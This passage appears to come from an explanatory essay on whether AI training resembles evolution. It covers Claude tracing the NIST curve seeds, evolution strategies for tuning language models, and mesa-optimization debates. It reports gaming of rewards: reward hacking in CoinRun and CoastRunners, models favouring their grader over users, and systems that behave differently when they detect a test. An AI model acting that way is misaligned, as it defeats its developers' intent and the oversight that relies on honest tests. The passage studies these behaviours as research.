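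It noticed that some of the 160-digit binary seeds, when split into five blocks of 32 digits, had a zero at the start of every block. A random seed has a one-in-32 chance of this, and the chance that at least four of the ten NIST seeds would have the pattern is about one in 5,810. A common generator called lrand48 would produce it every time, because it outputs only 31 digits, so the first digit of each block is always zero.

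Suppose the generator had seemed only 1 per cent likely beforehand, and every alternative gave the pattern a one-in-5,810 chance. By Bayes' rule, seeing the pattern then raises the generator's probability to 98 per cent. That figure is somewhat too high, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find one by chance. The hypothesis therefore needed a stricter test.

The seeds for the most widely used curves had no such pattern, because the program that made them had kept only part of each output. Claude used a standard mathematical method to reconstruct the generator's stored numbers, then ran the formula backwards to find its starting values, which were clock times in seconds since 1970. All ten seeds of this type, five from NIST and five from a related standard, came from times between May 1997 and April 1998.

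The cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer confirmed it independently. Valsorda reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that a newly written version of the generator reproduced the seeds. For example, starting it at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 gives the seed of the popular P-256 curve as candidate number 1,842.

This can't be a coincidence. There are about 63 million seconds in two years, so even 10,000 candidates for every starting time would give only about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> possible seeds. The chance that one of them would match a random 160-digit binary number is less than one in 10<sup>36</sup>. It was difficult to think of the right hypothesis and work out how to test it, but selecting it after that was easy.

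The explanation also makes a backdoor much less likely. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had only about 30 bits of choice, even if it could pick any starting time in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. A proposed method for planting a weak curve would have needed about 70 bits.

Nobody knows why the program skipped about half of the seeds that would have worked. The four seeds with the odd pattern also lead back to February 1984, which seems far too early. Doubling the clock times gives 17 April 1998, so Anthropic suggests that the program halved the clock value for some reason. The corrected date is just two weeks after the starting time for another of the curves, which makes this look less like an excuse to save the theory.

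The case has some clear strengths as evidence of abduction. Claude couldn't have memorised the answer, since nobody had published it, and the published explanation was wrong. Claude also had to come up with its own candidate explanation, which no multiple-choice test requires.

Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, is less impressed, pointing out that the search took a lot of brute force and that even the clever part, coming up with possibilities to check, was a kind of brute force at a higher level. The description is fair, but it also fits much of what detectives and scientists do. Generating many candidates and testing them is still abduction if the candidates are sensible enough for the search to finish.

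A more serious limitation is selective reporting. AI companies have good reason to publicise such successes and little reason to publish the puzzles their models fail to solve, so one case doesn't show how often a model can do this. Valsorda confirmed the answer but not the account of how Claude found it. Still, the case shows that a trained model can generate a correct explanation that people had missed, which refutes the claim that no trained system can.

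### The Jacobian counterexample

A discovery in mathematics provides similar evidence about generating candidates. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another, which turns (x, y) into (x − y², y), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for the first map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if a map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind will undo it.

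By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. One can check it by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse.

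Blind search is hard because there are so many possible maps. A map in three dimensions consists of three formulas, which have 168 coefficients in all if no term multiplies more than five variables together. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10<sup>80</sup> maps to try, so something has to guide the search toward promising candidates.

Finding a counterexample isn't quite abduction, because there is no surprising fact to explain. The conjecture also states exactly what a counterexample must do, whereas Claude had to decide what would count as a sign of a random-number generator. But both tasks require the step that critics consider hardest for machines, which is producing a good candidate that nobody has already listed. Memorisation can't explain the result, because no counterexample was known. Like the earlier example, though, this one was selected because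 it succeeded, so it shows what is possible but not how often it happens.

### What human writing contributes

A critic could accept both discoveries and still argue that the models got their ability to explain from human writing, which contains many diagnoses, detective stories and scientific arguments. It also contains the specific ideas Claude needed, including how old random-number generators work and that programmers often start them from the clock. On this view, the model combined familiar ideas in a new way but didn't invent a new kind of explanation.

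That seems right about the seeds, but it is also true of much human abduction. Adams and Leverrier, for example, knew about planets and how they attract one another before they explained the motion of Uranus.

Familiar explanations can fail, as Leverrier's later work shows. Mercury's orbit also strayed slightly from Newton's predictions, and in 1859 Leverrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Albert Einstein finally explained the orbit in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory of gravity with one in which matter curves space and time. That required new concepts, much as the hidden units do in the simulated world of Li and colleagues.

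Models have a strong record on problems that existing concepts can solve, such as the one that led to Neptune's discovery, but a weak record on problems that need new concepts, such as explaining Mercury's orbit. Failing within 200 actions in a simulated world is little evidence that they can't solve the second kind, since astronomers took more than half a century to explain Mercury's. But the published successes don't show that they can, because each right answer used concepts that people already had. A better test would be to train a model only on text written before 1905, give it the measurements of Mercury's orbit and see whether it proposes anything other than another planet.

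## How evolution and AI training compare

Claude's ability to trace the elliptic-curve seeds to an old random-number generator came from training. Nobody at Anthropic wrote a routine for it. People often compare such training to evolution. If the comparison is sound, language models are already artificial systems that evolved some ability to explain. Otherwise, their success is much weaker evidence about what selection can do.

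### The claim that AI systems are grown

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), describes AI systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase from co-founder Chris Olah. Engineers choose a network's architecture (how its parts connect), the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the network's internal mechanisms emerge from these. Similarly, a gardener chooses a species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis, but can't predict the plant's exact shape.

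Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same claim in "Grown, Not Crafted", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Lawfare's review, the claim is one of the book's core reasons for thinking AI is dangerous. The chapter's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 2*, adds that many of the assumptions people make about human inventions don't hold for AIs, even though AIs are code running on computers.

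Amodei gives an example of a mechanism that nobody designed. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the internal feature for "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Engineers chose a training loss that measured only how well the network predicted text, and the steps from Dallas to Austin developed because they helped with prediction.

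The claim is right about mechanisms but can mislead about aims. DeepSeek wanted a model that reasoned well, so it rewarded correct answers, much as a breeder mates the fastest horses. Engineers can also test a partly trained network, change its training data and return to an earlier copy.

The comparison with a plant has another weakness. A bean seed contains growth instructions that evolved over billions of years, whereas a network usually starts with random weights. In this respect, pretraining is more like the evolution of beans than the growth of a single bean plant.

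### Mutation and scoring as an estimate of the gradient

Evolution strategies, a family of methods that dates from the 1960s, show how mutation and scoring can approximate gradient descent. The program makes many randomly altered copies of a network, scores them, and moves the original toward the changes that went with high scores. The update is

θ<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>t−1</sub> + α × (1/(Nσ)) × Σ<sub>n</sub> R<sub>n</sub>ε<sub>n</sub>.

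Here θ is the list of weights, t counts the rounds and N is the number of mutants. The mutation ε<sub>n</sub> is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The program multiplies these numbers by σ, the size of the mutations, and adds the results to the weights. R<sub>n</sub> is the resulting mutant's reward, and α sets the length of the step. Everything after α estimates the gradient of the reward.

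A simple example is a network with two weights, x and y, and a reward of −(x − 3)² − (y − 2)², which is highest at (3, 2). The network starts at (1, 1), where the reward is −5. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses four evenly spread mutations with σ = 0.1, although real mutations are random.

| Mutation ε | Mutant's weights | Reward R | R × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | −4.42 | (−4.42, −4.42) |
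| (1, −1) | (1.1, 0.9) | −4.82 | (−4.82, 4.82) |
| (−1, 1) | (0.9, 1.1) | −5.22 | (5.22, −5.22) |
| (−1, −1) | (0.9, 0.9) | −5.62 | (5.62, 5.62) |

The last column adds up to (1.6, 0.8). Dividing by Nσ, which is 0.4, gives (4, 2), exactly the gradient that calculus gives at this point. With α = 0.1, the weights move to (1.4, 1.2) and the reward rises to −3.2.

That is better than any of the four mutants. Selection that kept only the best mutant would have reached −4.42. The evolution strategy does better because it also uses the failures, since a bad result from lowering both weights is evidence for raising them. The strategy therefore isn't a faithful model of biological selection, in which an organism that dies without offspring contributes nothing to the next generation.

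With random mutations, the gradient estimate is right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the number of weights. For a smooth reward and small mutations, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(N/d), where N is the number of mutants and d is the number of weights. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. With 30 mutants and 3 billion weights, the cosine is about 0.0001, so each step goes almost entirely in irrelevant directions. Many researchers therefore assumed the method couldn't work on large language models.

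### Language models tuned by mutation

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found that evolution can train models with up to 8 billion weights. They mutated every weight and used only 30 mutants per round, while earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. Before each update, the program rescaled the rewards, as DeepSeek's did, so that only differences between mutants affected the update.

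The task was Countdown, the number game mentioned earlier. For example, a player can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table compares evolution strategies with the best result from three versions of reinforcement learning.

| Model and number of weights | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
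| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning in every comparison, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning for each model and used the same settings for every evolutionary run. In a separate experiment that rewarded short answers, reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless the researchers added a penalty, but evolution strategies didn't. The researchers think this is because evolution strategies improve the average reward across many mutated copies of the model, and a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights doesn't raise that average much.

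One reason 30 mutants can be enough may be that pretraining leaves a model surrounded by useful variations, so a search doesn't have to find the best one. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that weights specialised for a range of tasks are dense around those of a pretrained model. It uses this in a method called RandOpt, which changes the weights at random, checks which changes help and combines the predictions of the resulting models.

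These results show that mutation can replace gradients in the last stage of training, after gradient descent had already built the models. An untrained network and its 30 mutants would all fail every Countdown problem, so the update would have no differences in reward to follow. This is also a form of directed selection, because the task was an explicit target.

### Variation, credit and inheritance

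In biological evolution, variation comes from copying errors and from mixing the genes of two parents, regardless of what the organism needs. Ordinary gradient descent works on a single network rather than a population and calculates how each weight should change, so chance enters mainly through the starting weights and the order of the examples. Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution, because the model writes several answers to a question and the reward favours some of them. But these answers are informed guesses, because a pretrained model mostly tries things that have some chance of working.

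Gradient descent is also much better at assigning credit, which means working out which parts of a system caused a success or failure. When an animal dies young, selection removes its good genes along with its bad ones, and it takes many lives and deaths to separate them. Backpropagation uses the network's known wiring to calculate how much each weight contributed to each error. This works only if everything between the weight and the error varies smoothly. A missing line of code has no gradient, so searches that rewrite programs, such as AlphaEvolve, have to propose changes and test them.

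The amount of information in each update also differs. Choosing the best of 1,000 offspring conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or about 10 bits. In pretraining, if the network gave the correct next token a probability of one in four, seeing that token conveys −log<sub>2</sub> 0.25, or 2 bits, and a batch of a million such tokens conveys up to 2 million bits. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong conveys at most 1 bit, however long the answer is, so the rewards for DeepSeek's 16 answers to a question conveyed at most about 16 bits. In this respect, reinforcement learning is much more like natural selection than like pretraining.

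Inheritance is another large difference. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or about 6 billion bits. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome contains less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each. It can't list the strengths of the connections, so it has to specify how the brain grows and learns instead. What an individual learns disappears at death unless others have learned it too. In training, each step starts from all the weights the previous step produced, so there is no comparable loss between steps.

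This difference in storage capacity may have made learning more likely to evolve in animals than in networks. A small genome can't store the answers to every situation, so general learning mechanisms are one of the few ways to cope with a changing world. A large network can memorise a great deal. That would fit the experiments in which in-context learning appeared in a network and then faded as the network stored more in its weights.

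Finally, nobody chooses what natural selection favors, whereas engineers choose every loss and reward in AI training, though they may not be aiming at the abilities that result. Pretraining, for example, has no separate reward for inferring a hidden cause. It therefore meets one of the two conditions for undirected selection, at least when nobody picks the data to teach that ability, but it fails the other, which is that variation be blind.

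### Whether an outer search produces an inner one

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training could produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. The usual comparison is with humans, because evolution selected for reproduction and produced animals that make plans, but people plan for many things besides having children and invented contraception to avoid having them.

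Training a network to solve mazes illustrates why one search process, gradient descent, might produce another. A network trained on a single maze can memorise the turns. But if the maze has 40 places where there may be a wall, there are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, possible mazes, and no network could memorise a route through each. A compact procedure that uses the positions of the walls to search for a route would work on all of them. Training on varied mazes should therefore favour that procedure, if gradient descent can find it.

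The inner objective might differ from the outer one. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. They rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but running to the end earned the reward just as reliably. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This shows that the agent learned to pursue something other than what was rewarded, but it doesn't confirm that the agent was a mesa-optimizer, because it may not have contained any internal search.

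Soares drew a more alarming conclusion from the comparison with evolution in the 2022 essay *A Central AI Alignment Problem*. Human abilities that evolved on the savannah extended to spaceflight, but the human tendency to pursue what evolution selected for did not extend with them. Soares expected a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to new domains but the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not.

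Quintin Pope replied in 2023, in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*, that the comparison pairs the wrong processes. Evolution worked on the genome, which shaped a learning process and some inborn rewards, and that learning process then shaped the mind, whereas training changes a network's weights directly. In his view, the genome is more like the set-up that engineers choose, and training is more like a person's learning over a lifetime.

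Pope also had a different explanation for the sudden growth of human abilities. For most of our history, nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died. Once language and culture let people pass on more than they lost, knowledge accumulated far faster than genes could change. The results of AI training aren't lost in this way, and language models start with much of human culture in their data, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump in AI from this cause.

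The best answer on Soares's side is that adjusting the weights directly doesn't give direct control over what they represent. Gradient descent responds only to performance on the training data, and many different networks perform equally well there. In CoinRun, training acted on the agent's weights with no genome in between and still produced the wrong goal. Large models also learn from context while they run, which is something like a second lifetime of learning inside the one that gradient descent controls. AI can also accumulate knowledge in new ways if it does its own research, a possibility that Pope accepted.

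Supporters of Pope's view can answer that the CoinRun failure is ordinary generalisation from poor data. The researchers greatly reduced it by moving the coin in some of the training levels. Engineers can look for such failures and retrain, whereas natural selection could not adapt people to contraception before it existed. This argument is persuasive for mistakes that tests reveal, but less so for a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

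*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* takes the argument from varied environments further. If the environments are diverse enough, every substitute for the training objective will fail in some of them, so only an agent that explicitly pursues the objective itself will do well in all of them. This assumes that training compares all possible agents, but an agent's early habits affect what it experiences later. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, a boat that happens to circle in a lagoon scores points there. The points reinforce the circling, so the boat may never reach the finish line and find out what winning would earn.

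The two sides mostly disagree about what AI systems will want and how suddenly their abilities will grow. They agree that an outer process can produce a learner that nobody wrote, and experiments with in-context learning support this. Pope seems to have the better case on how closely training resembles evolution. Selection among training set-ups is a more natural match for evolution, and *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models it by treating training recipes as a population in which more successful recipes leave more copies. A heritable feature, such as how strongly a recipe trains the model on a certain family of tasks, then becomes more common if it tends to accompany higher fitness. Such selection can backfire when the recipes improve a proxy at the expense of what their makers wanted.

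### Why traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes how often a model produces different behaviors, and some of its mathematics resembles that of evolution. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives an equation for how policies spread in a population of learners. Policies with an effective reward above the current average become more common and the rest decline, much as in the replicator equation that biologists use for competing types. Biologists usually treat fitness in that equation as given, but here the effective reward emerges from what the agents learn and how they interact.

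Suppose a model uses a general strategy in 1 per cent of its attempts and a task-specific trick in the other 99 per cent. The general strategy succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the trick 30 per cent. If each round of training scales the use of each in proportion to its success rate, the odds of the model using the general strategy double every round. After seven rounds they rise from 1:99 to 128:99, so the model uses the general strategy in 56 per cent of its attempts.

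However, the model also gets better at whatever it practises. If the trick's success rate reaches 60 per cent after three rounds, the odds stop changing at 8:99 and the general strategy stays at about 7 per cent. A strategy that starts at zero stays there in this arithmetic, however good it is. This is a simple version of the problem that some models had with switching tools in the locked-chest puzzles.

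Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of reasoning into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test explanations they had previously only argued about. The team checked it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many environments.

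An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps to explain why. In this model, which strategy wins depends on how well each one works at first, how fast the model improves at it, and how far that improvement transfers to other environments. For example, a model might make 10,000 attempts in training, using a general strategy 10 per cent of the time and local tricks otherwise. In a single environment, it would practise the local trick 9,000 times and the general strategy 1,000 times. If the same attempts were spread over 100 environments, it would practise each local trick only 90 times but would still get 1,000 attempts' worth of practice at the general strategy, as long as practice in one environment helps fully in the others.

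The rarer the general strategy is at the start, the more environments it needs to outcompete local skills. *Physics of RL* finds this pattern only when the general strategy gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. It also assumes, unrealistically, that getting better at local skills never helps the general strategy. A reader commenting below the essay suggested adding a penalty for each skill, which should favour one general strategy over a hundred local skills.

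These researchers are most interested in reward-seeking, a general strategy in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. The circling boat hacked its reward but wasn't reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. Meinke, who worked on the Apollo framework, thinks today's models are fairly consistently reward-seeking.

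Evidence that training makes models favor their grader is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Beneficial traits can also spread through training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, and found that these could extend beyond the areas covered in training.

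The same mathematics should apply to habits such as asking what could have caused a failure or checking an answer before giving it. These habits are useful in many environments, so varied training could spread them even without rewarding them directly. Reward-seeking could spread for the same reason, and a model that has learned to produce whatever explanation a grader will accept may look much like one that has learned to find the right explanation.

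### The main experiments side by side

The table lists what people supplied in the main computer experiments and what arose on its own. A way of learning that nobody wrote appeared in three of them: Avida's trail followers, AutoML-Zero and the models trained on DNA. The first two needed tasks whose right answers changed from case to case. DNA sequences vary so much that they may provide a similar condition without anyone arranging it.

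| Experiment | Substrate | Copying | Score | Learning rule supplied | What arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup of random programs (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) | Random bytes and an interpreter | By the programs, once they can | None | None | Self-copying programs |
| Soup with niches (Cicala and colleagues) | Random Z80 code | By the programs, once they can | Tests on 32 polynomials | None | Self-copying, arithmetic, conditional halting |
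| Avida, logic functions (Lenski and colleagues) | Virtual computer and a hand-written ancestor | By the programs | Nine logic functions | None | EQU |
| Avida, trails (Pontes and colleagues) | Virtual computer and an ancestor that can't move | By an instruction in the ancestor | Progress along a trail | None | Movement, error recovery, associative learning |
| AutoML-Zero (Real and colleagues) | 65 mathematical operations | By an outer program | Accuracy on new examples | None, but a step reserved for learning | Backpropagation and refinements of it |
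| AlphaEvolve | Code and a pretrained language model | By an outer program | An evaluator that the user writes | None during the search | Better algorithms |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues) | An agent's code and a fixed language model | By an outer program, with edits by the agents | Programming tasks | None during the search | Better tools and ways of working |
| Evo2 (Breslow and colleagues) | Neural network and DNA sequences | None, since one network changes | Prediction of the next letter | Gradient descent | In-context learning |
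| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | Pretrained language model | None, since one network changes | Correct answers and format | Reinforcement learning with gradients | Longer reasoning, more checking |
| Evolution strategies (Qiu and colleagues) | Pretrained language models | 30 mutants per round, by an outer program | Reward on Countdown | Average of mutations, weighted by reward | Higher accuracy |
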